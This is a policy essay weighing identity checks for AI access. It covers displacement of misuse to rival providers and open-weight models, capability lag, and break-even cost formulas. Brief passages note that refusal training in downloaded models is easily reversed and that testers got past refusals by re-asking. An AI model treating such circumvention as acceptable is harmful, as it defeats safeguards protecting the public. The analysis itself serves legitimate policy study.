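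### What happened when adult websites had to check ages

Twenty-five US states have passed laws since 2023 requiring pornography websites to verify that visitors are adults, for example with a government ID. Pornhub, the largest of these sites, blocked visitors from almost all of these states instead of checking their ages. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and stayed open. This helped researchers study how the laws changed behavior, since the laws took effect at different times and the alternative sites were easy to identify.

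In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 Americans who had installed tracking software on their computers or phones. They compared devices in each state that Pornhub blocked with devices in states that still had access, from 16 weeks before the block to 8 weeks after. Time spent on Pornhub moved in parallel in the two groups until the block. The panel company knew where each device's owner lived, so the researchers could follow people who hid their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another state or country.

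Time spent on Pornhub fell by 54%, but time spent on all adult websites together fell by 8%. Data from Pornhub alone could have made the law look much more successful than it was.

The researchers then looked at the 25 most popular sites. Of every 100 minutes people had spent on sites that later restricted access, about 59 stayed on those sites, which the researchers attribute to VPNs. Another 21 moved to sites that didn't comply with the law, and 21 stopped (figures are rounded). If the blocked viewing counts as the harm, the displacement share was about 0.8. Because half of all viewing was already on non-complying sites, the laws reduced total time on the 25 sites by only about 10%.

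Almost all the viewing that left the complying sites went to XVideos and XNXX, which people already knew, and the researchers detected no meaningful shift to the 200,000 or so smaller adult sites in their data. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Google searches. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main complying site had fallen by 51%, while searches for a major non-complying site had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. These percentages have different baselines, so subtracting one from another doesn't give the share of searches that moved elsewhere.

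The comparison with AI needs some care. The laws aimed to protect children, but the panel contained only adults, who could legally watch. Indirect evidence about teenagers is contradictory. Adults under 25 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, but viewing fell more on computers in homes with children than in homes without them. The panel also did not capture private browsing, and it consisted mostly of desktop computers, though most people watch on phones. Finally, Pornhub's block gave visitors no chance to show an ID and continue, so the 0.8 measures the response to a complete block, even among people who would willingly have shown ID.

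Despite these limits, the study shows that displacement doesn't require criminal skill. Ordinary people using only a search engine moved four-fifths of the blocked activity elsewhere within weeks, because the alternatives were free and nearly identical.

### Why crime often doesn't move

Research on ordinary crime is more encouraging. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit, for example through better locks or lighting. Many evaluations looked for displacement in several ways, which gave more than 570 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations, while 27% showed a fall in crime that the project hadn't targeted, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

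The 26% figure measures how often researchers found some displacement, not how much crime moved. To estimate the amount, Guerette and Bowers looked at 13 studies with enough data on nearby areas. When crime did move there, the increase tended to be smaller than the reduction the project had achieved, so the projects were still worthwhile on average. Later reviews, which pooled effect sizes instead of counting results, also found that nearby areas were at least as likely to benefit as to suffer.

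According to *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, new identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no sign of a shift to a range of other crimes the fraudsters might have turned to. In London, many women gave up street prostitution after police closed streets and patrolled intensively, because they had done it mainly as an easy way to make money.

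Offenders often stop rather than move elsewhere, because moving takes effort. A burglar who knows the streets, escape routes and hours when people are out in one district has to learn them again in another. Someone who steals the odd item from the local supermarket won't drive across town to do it. Crime can also fall in places the new measures don't cover. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, attribute this to offenders' uncertainty about how far the extra risk extends and their exaggerated belief that the crime is no longer worthwhile. A burglar who hears about new patrols may avoid the next neighborhood too.

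These reviews have the most evidence on the kind of displacement that matters least for AI. Almost half of the observations concerned movement to another place, usually one close by, and only 9% concerned a change of method. Distance discourages burglars from moving to another neighborhood, but it matters very little to someone choosing between two websites. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also warns that offenders may move to places where no data are available or to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud, so the studies may undercount displacement.

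A diffusion of benefits is still possible online. If newspapers report that one AI company has started checking passports, a casual misuser may assume that all of them do. The effect would probably be weak, however, because the misuser can test that assumption in a minute by opening another company's sign-up form. Doing so carries little risk, whereas a burglar who guesses wrong about patrols may go to prison.

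### When abuse is likely to move between AI providers

These results probably differ because viewers of adult sites had a free and almost identical alternative, while Swedish cheque fraudsters apparently had nothing as good to turn to. How much abuse moves therefore depends mainly on whether misusers have a close substitute, how hard it is to switch, how determined they are, and whether checks elsewhere are equally strict.

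How well another model can serve as a substitute depends on what the misuser wants to do. Almost any current model can write spam or fake reviews, so a strict check at one provider would probably move most of that abuse to other providers. Very few models may be good enough to find unknown flaws in well-protected software. If all the providers of those models had similar checks, an attacker would have to use a weaker model or get past the checks. Distillers fall between these cases because several strong models are worth copying, but the strongest is worth the most.

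Switching between AI providers is usually easy. A chat user needs a new account, and a developer can often redirect software to another company's API by changing a few lines of code. Switching is harder for some misusers, because a person who has spent weeks finding prompts that get around one model's refusals may have to start again with another. But a few days of work won't deter a group that expects to earn thousands of dollars.

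Professional criminals are generally more likely than amateurs to move elsewhere when blocked, and the same is presumably true of people who misuse AI models. Professionals know the alternatives, including resold access, and finding a new route is worth more effort to them because they can use it many times. But the evidence from adult sites shows that amateurs also move when doing so takes almost no effort. An ID check should therefore stop the most amateurs when other providers also require ID, and far fewer when a rival requires only an email address.

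Currently, OpenAI and Anthropic ask some users for documents, while Google relies mostly on lighter checks for its API. Suppose (with invented numbers) two providers each have 100 misusers, and a document check stops 60 of them. If only one provider introduces the check, 48 of the 60 sign up with the other and 12 give up, so the displacement share is 0.8. If both introduce it, each blocks 60 of its own misusers, and 48 from each side try the other provider. Most of them lack usable documents, so the second check stops three-quarters of them, and only 12 from each side get in. The displacement share falls to 0.2. A check at one provider prevents abuse by 12 people, while checks at both prevent abuse by 96, eight times as many.

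The first provider's records would show 60 misusers blocked in both cases. The provider would need to know what its rivals were doing to tell whether its check reduced overall abuse. The second case also overstates the reduction, because misusers could still turn to stolen accounts, resellers or open-weight models.

Some evidence from money laundering suggests that it helps when checks match. In *No Country for Dirty Money?*, Lee, Fracassi and Roukny found that stronger anti-laundering policies reduced trade between countries by 4%, mainly in goods that launderers favor. The reduction was smaller when the two countries' rules were more alike. Launderers may have been avoiding the stricter partner and had less reason to do so once the rules matched. But honest traders who disliked dealing with two sets of paperwork would produce the same pattern. The researchers also found no measurable effect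 on fraud or on drug and human trafficking, so matching rules may not reduce the underlying crime.

Displacing abuse can also make it harder to detect. Anthropic could trace the distillation campaigns because the distillers were using its service, where it could study their requests. If a passport check had sent them to a provider that monitors less, the same harm might have continued undetected. A provider with good monitoring and lax competitors may therefore prevent more harm by admitting some suspicious users and watching them closely than by turning them away, at least when they can't do much damage before the provider intervenes.

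AI companies could measure displacement much as Brown and colleagues did. A provider could introduce its check in some countries a few months before others. Its rivals could then count how many of their new abusive accounts shared payment details or request patterns with accounts the provider had blocked, and see whether that number rose first in the countries with the check.

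## What does a check achieve when similar models can be downloaded?

Even if every AI company ran the same checks, someone intent on misuse could download an open-weight model instead. How much misuse a check prevents therefore depends on how capable the downloadable models are and how soon they catch up with the models that require a check.

### Why nobody can check the user of a downloaded model

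Anthropic can read and refuse a request to Claude because the request passes through computers it controls. The developer of a downloaded model can't do either. It has no account to close and no way to take back the copies, and there is no log unless the user keeps one.

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it. Users who download the model can often reverse that training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They may not need to reverse it to get help with harmful tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that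 GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI.

### Hardware, skill and hosting companies

The largest open-weight models are free to download but expensive to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, about as much as 44 high-end consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Few amateurs own that much hardware, and running a model across dozens of cards takes some skill.

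*Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 result that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. People who can only run a model at home have to wait for these smaller models to catch up, so an identity check keeps frontier capabilities from them somewhat longer than from people with expensive hardware.

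Many people avoid the hardware problem by paying a company, often the developer, to run the model for them. Moonshot, for example, began selling access to its newer Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, 12 days before it was due to release the files (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Other companies host models they didn't make.

A hosting company could ask for ID, monitor requests and close accounts, as Anthropic does. Its checks would mainly affect people who can't run a large model themselves, who probably have the fewest alternatives. But a customer turned away by one host can get the same model from another, so a check at a single host would probably move nearly all the abuse it blocked to other hosts. A customer can also rent bare machines and install the model on them, in which case the company renting them out has no requests to monitor.

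### How far behind are open-weight models?

People who download a model to misuse it also have to accept one that is weaker than the best closed models, whose files the developers keep private. Researchers usually measure this gap in time. They take an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and find how much earlier a closed model first did as well.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag with an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI) made the same kind of comparison with an index of cybersecurity ability. AISI used its own hacking tasks and simulated company networks.

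| Source | What the tests covered | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated attacks on networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |

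The figures differ partly because of their dates. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's files on 4 November, after Barry's comparison, so the cybersecurity gap may have narrowed since. The gap also grows until a better open-weight model appears, which is the only reason Kimi's gap rose from 64 days when its files came out to 93 by early December. All these comparisons use closed models that the public could see, and Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

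The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public tests but by 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the secret tests are probably a better guide to how it would handle a new task.

Even within cybersecurity, the gap depends on the task. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of finding software flaws (84.5% against 83.8%), but much lower on a test of turning flaws into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%). In a six-hour trial, it completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. For now, this is a fairly good position for defenders,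 because they can do a lot with a model that only finds flaws, but attackers also have to exploit them.

There is much less evidence on biology. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind two closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on both hacking and biology tasks. AISI warns against applying its cybersecurity results to other abilities. We also can't infer from a model's score on biology questions whether it could get an untrained person through the laboratory work.

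### What is a six-month delay worth?

Suppose criminals would use a new model to steal $10 million a month from small firms (the figures are invented). A check keeps them all out, but six months later an equally capable model can be downloaded, and the thefts begin. The check has prevented $60 million of theft, and making it stricter or keeping it longer wouldn't prevent any more. If half the thefts had gone ahead through resold accounts during those six months, it would have prevented only $30 million.

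Now suppose defenders get the model at once and spend the six months fixing flaws, which cuts later thefts to $2 million a month. Over two years, the criminals steal $36 million. Without the check, they would have stolen $96 million if firms had still finished the repairs in six months, so the check saves $60 million. But firms recovering from break-ins may work more slowly. If the repairs had taken a year without the check, the criminals would have stolen $144 million, so the check saves $108 million. A delay therefore prevents more than six months of harm only if it helps defenders finish sooner.

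If a capability adds a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe such as a pandemic, a six-month delay removes about half a percentage point of risk. That could justify a lot of inconvenience for users, but the full annual risk returns once the capability can be downloaded, unless defenses have improved by then.

If a provider keeps releasing better models, its checks can keep misusers roughly half a year behind for as long as open-weight models trail by that much. Checks that hinder distillation might widen the gap, since open-weight developers can use distillation to catch up. A strict check on an older model is harder to defend, because anyone with the hardware or an account at a hosting company can already use an equally good open-weight model.

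### What are attackers using?

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC blamed the wide availability of hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks are programs that let an AI model carry out an attack step by step. Their developers intended them for security testers, who break into a client's systems with permission. Artex, currently the best known, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

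The NCSC did not say how many attackers used open-weight models and how many used resold access. The split matters because identity checks can affect only the resellers. Some attackers still pay resellers, which suggests that closed models offer them something extra, perhaps better results or less trouble with hardware.

The open-weight models are cheaper to use. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker may accept that in order to try about 70 targets for the price of one with Claude.

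### Should we count only the harm a model adds?

According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses that attackers were exploiting were new, and the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. This fits the marginal-risk argument in debates about open-weight models, which is that we should judge a model by the harm it adds to what people could already do with search engines, textbooks, existing software and other models.

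Suppose a gang could break into 10 firms a month without AI, 30 with the best downloadable model and 33 with a frontier model. A check on the frontier model would then prevent 3 break-ins a month, not all 33 or the 23 that AI made possible, because the gang would still commit 30 with the downloadable model, a displacement share of about 0.9.

I would count speed and cost as well as new abilities, and the NCSC's findings show why.

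The frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale, though they gave attackers no new kind of attack. Attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten password that once went unnoticed for years. Evaluators who checked only whether attackers could do anything new would have missed the rise in attacks.

The argument also depends heavily on what a new model is compared with. Each model may add only a little to the one before, but ten such additions can amount to a lot. And if two providers each cite the other's model as proof that their own adds nothing, neither will check anyone, even though checks at both would have prevented harm.

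### Refused users can download models too

Open-weight models also help legitimate users whom a provider turns away, so they reduce the harm of a false rejection as well as the benefit of a check. Willison noted that when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. It cost half as much as Opus 5.5. A student without an acceptable ID could do most coursework about as well with it. People who don't want a company to have their passport or conversations can run a smaller model privately.

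Companies find it harder than criminals to switch to downloaded models. A bank needs security reviews and somebody to call when the model fails, which a criminal can do without. *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI* reported that foreign banks were looking for more providers after the US government temporarily restricted their access to Anthropic's newest models. Ignacio Bernal, chief AI officer at the Spanish bank Santander, told Fintech Brainfood that he worried about losing his supply of AI, but also asked, "Can I trust open-weight models?"

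Whether open-weight models strengthen or weaken the case for a check depends on whether misusers or legitimate users who are refused can replace the frontier model more easily. Suppose a check prevents $10 million of harm and costs refused users $2 million in lost work (invented figures again). If an open-weight model replaces 80% of the misuse and 80% of the lost work, the check still prevents $2 million of harm at a cost of $0.4 million, a ratio of five to one, as before. If it replaces 90% of the misuse but only half of the lost work, the benefit and the cost are both $1 million, so the check has no net benefit. In both cases, people who pass the check still have to spend time and hand over documents.

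### Is it already too late to restrict access?

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that debating who should have access to Anthropic's Mythos had little point because freely available models had caught up. That week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had urged organizations to prepare for AI-driven attacks. Uren took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep AI's hacking abilities away from criminals.

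His claim was probably a few months premature. The best open-weight model that June was GLM-5.2, which AISI found comparable to closed models from the previous November and February. Mythos Preview came out after those models, in April, with one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. The US government's testing center, CAISI, likewise judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Restricting Mythos therefore kept from attackers a level of hacking ability that they couldn't get from open-weight models at the time.

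By autumn his argument looked better. In October, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. The model reverse-engineered the fixes and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. No check at Anthropic or OpenAI could have prevented a criminal from doing the same with GLM-5.3.

### Do defenders use the time?

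AISI instead describes the same gap as "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. On this view, a check that will eventually become useless can still be worth having.

Events in 2026 give this some support. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers issued security fixes at record rates over the summer, and that attacks had not risen comparably by 22 September. The rise in attacks that the NCSC reported in November came after months of repairs. We would expect this order if the delay had helped, although nobody knows what would have happened if criminals had got Mythos in April.

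The work was far from finished when the attacks increased. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of serious flaws disclosed in October, which some called "Black October", and reports that emergency response teams were strained. He thought the strain looked like "the system working", with more people and money going into repairs. But Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, had warned in September that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers. The Firefox result shows another difficulty, since attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw before users have the update.

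Extra time seems to help software makers more than the organizations that use their products. The NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the incidents it has seen. An organization that has left an old password exposed for five years may well not fix it if given another six months.

Six months is also a short time to prepare for biological threats. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months to go from the published genome to approval, which was exceptionally fast, and their developers knew which virus they were fighting. Governments could use a delay to improve disease surveillance or the screening of DNA orders, but they can't immunize people against a pathogen that hasn't been identified.

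### Would limits on open-weight releases help?

AISI warns that releasing a dangerous model's files creates a lasting risk that nobody can undo. That is the main premise for arguing that identity checks make sense only if somebody also limits the release of open-weight models, but AISI doesn't draw this conclusion. It values open-weight models for privacy, research and independence from providers, and it recommends combining several safety measures.

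Z.ai has come closest to putting the idea into practice. In August 2026, it at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By mid-October, Barry was ranking GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for cybersecurity, so the restriction seems to have delayed its general release by about two months at most. Even that short delay was useful if defenders used the time well.

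The word "only" makes the view too strong, because a check can prevent harm during the delay even if nobody limits open-weight releases. Limits could lengthen the delay, but only if they covered the leading open-weight developers. By Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. A limit on American developers alone would not have lengthened the delay that day, since anyone could still have downloaded Kimi. If Chinese developers had held back their models and nobody else had offered anything better than Ergo, the delay would have nearly doubled, from 93 days to 177.

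Limits on open-weight releases would also hurt legitimate users whom providers refuse. Someone Anthropic bars because of where they live can currently download a model about three months behind the best. With limits, they would wait longer for an equivalent model, so a mistaken refusal would harm them more.

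## How can the right level of strictness be calculated?

A stricter check usually stops more misusers but also more legitimate users, so comparing two checks requires measuring both effects in the same unit. Money is the usual choice, although it is an awkward measure of deaths or lost privacy. The right level of strictness is the one with the lowest total of what legitimate users lose, what the checks cost and the harm misusers still do.

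### The three costs

As a formula, the total cost at strictness s is:

C(s) = N·r(s)·b + (N + M)·c(s) + M·h·[a(s) + (1 − a(s))·d]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of legitimate applicants |
| M | Number of misusers who apply |
| r | Share of legitimate applicants lost, through refusal or abandonment |
| b | Value of access to a lost user, over their next-best option |
| c | Cost of one check, to the provider and the applicant together |
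| a | Share of misusers the check admits |
| h | Harm done by each misuser who gets in |
| d | Displacement share |

The first term is the loss to legitimate users who don't get access. The second is the cost of checking everybody, including the misusers. The third is the harm that remains, which is all the harm intended by admitted misusers plus a fraction d of the harm intended by blocked misusers.

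In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 10 of them misusers, a was 0.4 and d was 0.5. The remaining harm was 10 × h × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 7h, so the check prevented the harm that 3 misusers would have caused.

As in the marginal-risk argument, b and h should count only what the model adds. A student who would get $1,000 of value a year from a frontier model and $800 from an open-weight one loses $200 a year if refused access. If a fraudster steals $100,000 with the model but would have stolen $40,000 without any AI, the provider can set h to $60,000, or set it to $100,000 and count the $40,000 as displacement. It shouldn't subtract the $40,000 twice.

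### The break-even rule

The expression in square brackets equals d + a·(1 − d). The first part, d, is harm that happens however strict the check is, so only the second part matters when comparing two checks. If the stricter check blocks B more misusers, it prevents B·h·(1 − d) of harm. Tightening is worthwhile as long as:

B·h·(1 − d) > value lost by extra legitimate users + extra checking costs

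Dividing the right-hand side by B·(1 − d) gives the break-even harm, the harm each blocked misuser would have to do for the stricter check to be worthwhile. The provider then doesn't need an exact figure for h, only a good reason to think h is above or below the break-even harm.

A provider could apply the rule one step at a time, from phone number to ID to selfie, and stop when the next step isn't worthwhile. It should also test combinations of steps. An ID scan alone may stop few misusers, since anyone can upload a stolen document, but an ID scan and a selfie together could be worthwhile.

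### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A provider has 1,000,000 legitimate applicants and 100 misusers a year. A stricter check would lose another 5% of the legitimate applicants, who value access at $200 each. It would cost $2 more per applicant and block 50 more misusers.

The 50,000 lost users are $10 million worse off in total, and the extra checking costs about $2 million. Dividing the combined $12 million by the 50 misusers stopped gives a break-even point of $240,000 of harm per misuser. If the displacement share is 0.8, the check prevents only a fifth of the harm those misusers would have caused. This is equivalent to stopping 10 misusers, so the break-even point rises to $1.2 million.

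The provider can also start with an estimate of harm and solve for the displacement share. If it believes each misuser would do $1 million of harm, the misusers the check blocks would do $50 million in total. The check has to prevent at least $12 million of that harm, so it is worthwhile only if the displacement share is below 0.76.

The check stops 50% of misusers and only 5% of legitimate users, but it turns away 1,000 legitimate users for each extra misuser it blocks because there are 10,000 legitimate applicants for every misuser. It would have to turn away no more than one legitimate applicant in 20,000 to block at least as many misusers as legitimate users.

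The number of misusers therefore matters as much as the harm each one does. If there were 1,000 misusers and the check still stopped half of them, the break-even harm per misuser would be $24,000 instead of $240,000.

### Checking only people who want a hazardous capability

Now suppose the provider checks only people who want a hazardous capability, such as help with turning software flaws into working attacks. 10,000 legitimate users and 80 misusers apply. The check is more thorough and costs $50 per applicant. Access is also worth more, so each lost user costs $2,000. The check loses 5% of the legitimate applicants and blocks 40 more misusers.

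The 500 legitimate users who lose access forgo $1 million in total, and the checks cost about $500,000. The checks break even if each misuser they block would otherwise have caused about $37,600 in harm, or $188,000 if the displacement share is 0.8. For each misuser blocked, 12 or 13 legitimate users lose access.

| Displacement share | Break-even harm, checking everyone | Break-even harm, checking only the hazardous capability |
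|---|---|---|
| 0 | $240,000 | $37,600 |
| 0.5 | $480,000 | $75,200 |
| 0.8 | $1.2 million | $188,000 |
| 0.95 | $4.8 million | $752,000 |

Each check and each lost user costs more than before, but one applicant in 126 is now a misuser instead of one in 10,000.

The broad check can be the better choice even though the narrow check has a lower break-even. It blocks 10 more misusers for an extra $10.5 million, so with no displacement it is better if those 10 would each do more than about $1.05 million of harm. Both checks stop half of the misusers they cover, so the extra 10 come from the 20 who never asked for the hazardous capability. They are more likely to be spammers than people planning a major attack, which favors the narrow check.

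The narrow check works only if the provider can keep the capability from everyone else. Otherwise, misusers have no reason to apply for access. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to train a model so that a developer can give skills in virology or cybersecurity to some users and not others. The versions without those skills performed much like models whose training data had left those subjects out. But the largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has more than 500 times as many.

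### How the US Treasury used a break-even

The US Treasury made a similar calculation for a rule requiring banks to identify anyone who owns 25% or more of a company opening an account. FinCEN (2015), the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, couldn't estimate how much crime the rule would prevent, so it calculated the reduction needed to justify the rule's costs. This came to 0.57% of annual US criminal proceeds other than drug sales, or about $1.4 billion. FinCEN deliberately overestimated the costs, allowing $10 billion for computer systems alone. The final version put the required reduction at 0.6%, according to GAO's *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2016).

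FinCEN had no data showing that the rule would reduce laundering by even 0.6%, so the low break-even does not show that the rule was worth its cost. The American Bankers Association called FinCEN's assumptions about the benefits unsubstantiated and overly optimistic (ABA Banking Journal, 2016). Data on laundering are also too poor for anyone to detect a 0.6% fall afterward. A break-even is useful only if there is evidence that the real figure is higher or lower.

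FinCEN also treated two of the inputs as close to zero. It expected the rule to put off few legitimate businesses, because a company can hardly operate in the United States without a bank account there. It expected little activity to move abroad, because most other countries already required the same disclosure. An AI provider can't assume either, since both legitimate users and misusers can switch to another model within minutes.

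The banking rule offers a benchmark for c. GAO reports an estimate of 20 to 40 minutes per business customer and total costs of $148 million to $287 million a year, or roughly $14 to $26 for each of 10.8 million new accounts. In its preliminary assessment, FinCEN found that customers' time made up close to half of the first-year costs it could quantify. A five-minute selfie check should cost less than the banking check, but a provider that counts only its contractor's fees will leave out users' time and underestimate c.

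### Do the people who give up need access least?

In the first example, access is worth $200 to each lost user. If the people who gave up were mostly those who cared least about access, and it was worth only $20 to each of them, the break-even would fall from $240,000 to $60,000. If they were mostly people with more at stake, and access was worth $600 to each of them, the break-even would rise to $640,000.

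Economists have a theory of why hassle might drive away the people who would benefit least. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) studied welfare programs and used the word "ordeals" for burdens whose only purpose is to make applying unpleasant. Suppose one person would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another only 10. An ordeal that reduces each person's well-being by 11 units deters the second person but not the first, so the benefit goes to the person who gains more from it, even though the ordeal itself is pure waste.

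This reasoning can backfire when applied to AI. A fraudster who expects to make $50,000 will put up with an hour of forms, while a student who wants help with an essay may give up. Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument requires the burden to fall much more heavily on impostors than on the intended recipients, and tedious paperwork doesn't meet that condition.

Having to give a real name may burden misusers more than legitimate users. FinCEN expected law-abiding customers to lose little by disclosing who owned a company, while criminals risked losing their assets or going to prison. An ID check puts a similar burden on casual misusers, but not on professionals who buy verified accounts. It also burdens some legitimate users heavily, such as dissidents.

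The best test of the theory comes from research on disability benefits. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied what happened when the US Social Security Administration closed field offices that helped people apply. They compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later. The closings added about 10 minutes to the drive to the nearest office, 5 minutes to the wait at neighboring offices, and 3 days to the time it took to process applications.

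Applications fell by 10%, but the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. The share of applicants who qualified therefore fell by about 7%, whereas it would have risen if the hassle had mainly put off people with weak claims. The effects were largest for people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings. By the government's standard of who deserved benefits, the closings cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved. Deshpande and Li found a net gain only in the extreme case where just the most severely disabled counted as deserving.

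The applicants who gave up behaved as if their time was worth $100 an hour, though many had low earnings. So when a user abandons a five-minute check, the provider shouldn't infer that they thought access wasn't worth five minutes of their time. The user may have misunderstood a form or expected to fail.

Other programs give different results. Deshpande and Li cite an experiment in Indonesia in which having to apply in person deterred richer households more than poor ones. In a US experiment they also cite, helping people apply for food assistance brought in recipients who were healthier and qualified for smaller benefits than average, which suggests that the difficulty of applying had been keeping out people with less need.

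These results may differ because the hassles differ. A long queue is the biggest burden for people whose time is valuable. In their appendix, Deshpande and Li show that the same economic model gives the opposite result if the burden is mental effort instead of time, because a confusing form is hardest for people who are already struggling. An ID check is probably more like the confusing form than the queue, because it takes little time but requires people to find the right document, match its spelling and photograph it well.

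Some users, such as blind people, may find a check especially hard and access especially valuable. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of identity checks for government services, one blind participant used AI to confirm that he had photographed his ID correctly. Another said AI had made him more independent. If a provider required a photo of an ID before giving access to that AI, such users would need the AI to pass the check.

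A provider could therefore treat refusals and abandonment separately. It has no reason to value refused users below the average, since someone can be refused for a worn passport, which has no bearing on how much they need a model. It could ask a random sample of people who abandon the check why they stopped, or let some of them in without it and measure how much they use the model.

### Rare catastrophes

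An average figure for h makes sense for credit card fraud, where there are many cases and banks record the losses. It is much harder to interpret for epidemics, where almost all misusers would do no harm but one might kill millions.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the risk from lone attackers by multiplying the number of people able to make a dangerous virus by the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an epidemic took off, and the likely deaths. He then imagined an AI model that enabled another 10% of science graduates to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. In this scenario, the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.15% to about 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he valued at about $100 billion.

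The broad check's $12 million cost is tiny next to $100 billion. The check would pay for itself by removing 1/8,000 of the added risk, or 1/1,700 if the displacement share were 0.8. Even if Righetti's estimate were a hundred times too high, the check would break even by removing just over 1% of the risk, assuming no displacement.

This argument justifies too much, because it would also support a check that cost a hundred times as much and removed just over 1% of the risk. To choose between checks, a provider needs to know how much risk each one removes. An ID check could prevent almost none of the harm, however large h is, because someone planning a biological attack may well pass it.

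The broad check could also increase the risk of a catastrophe, because the 50,000 legitimate users it loses may include people who work on vaccines or disease surveillance. If losing them raised the risk of an epidemic by one part in 8,000, that would cancel the check's benefit.

Estimates of the risk are also very uncertain. In Righetti's scenario, the 90% range for total expected deaths ran from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Much of the average came from a small chance of epidemics that kill over 100 million people. When he left those out, the average number of deaths per epidemic in his sources fell from 1–4.5 million to 0.4–1.1 million.

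A rare experiment has tested some of the assumptions behind such forecasts. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with only the internet, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI models from mid-2025. The difference was small enough to be chance. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed.

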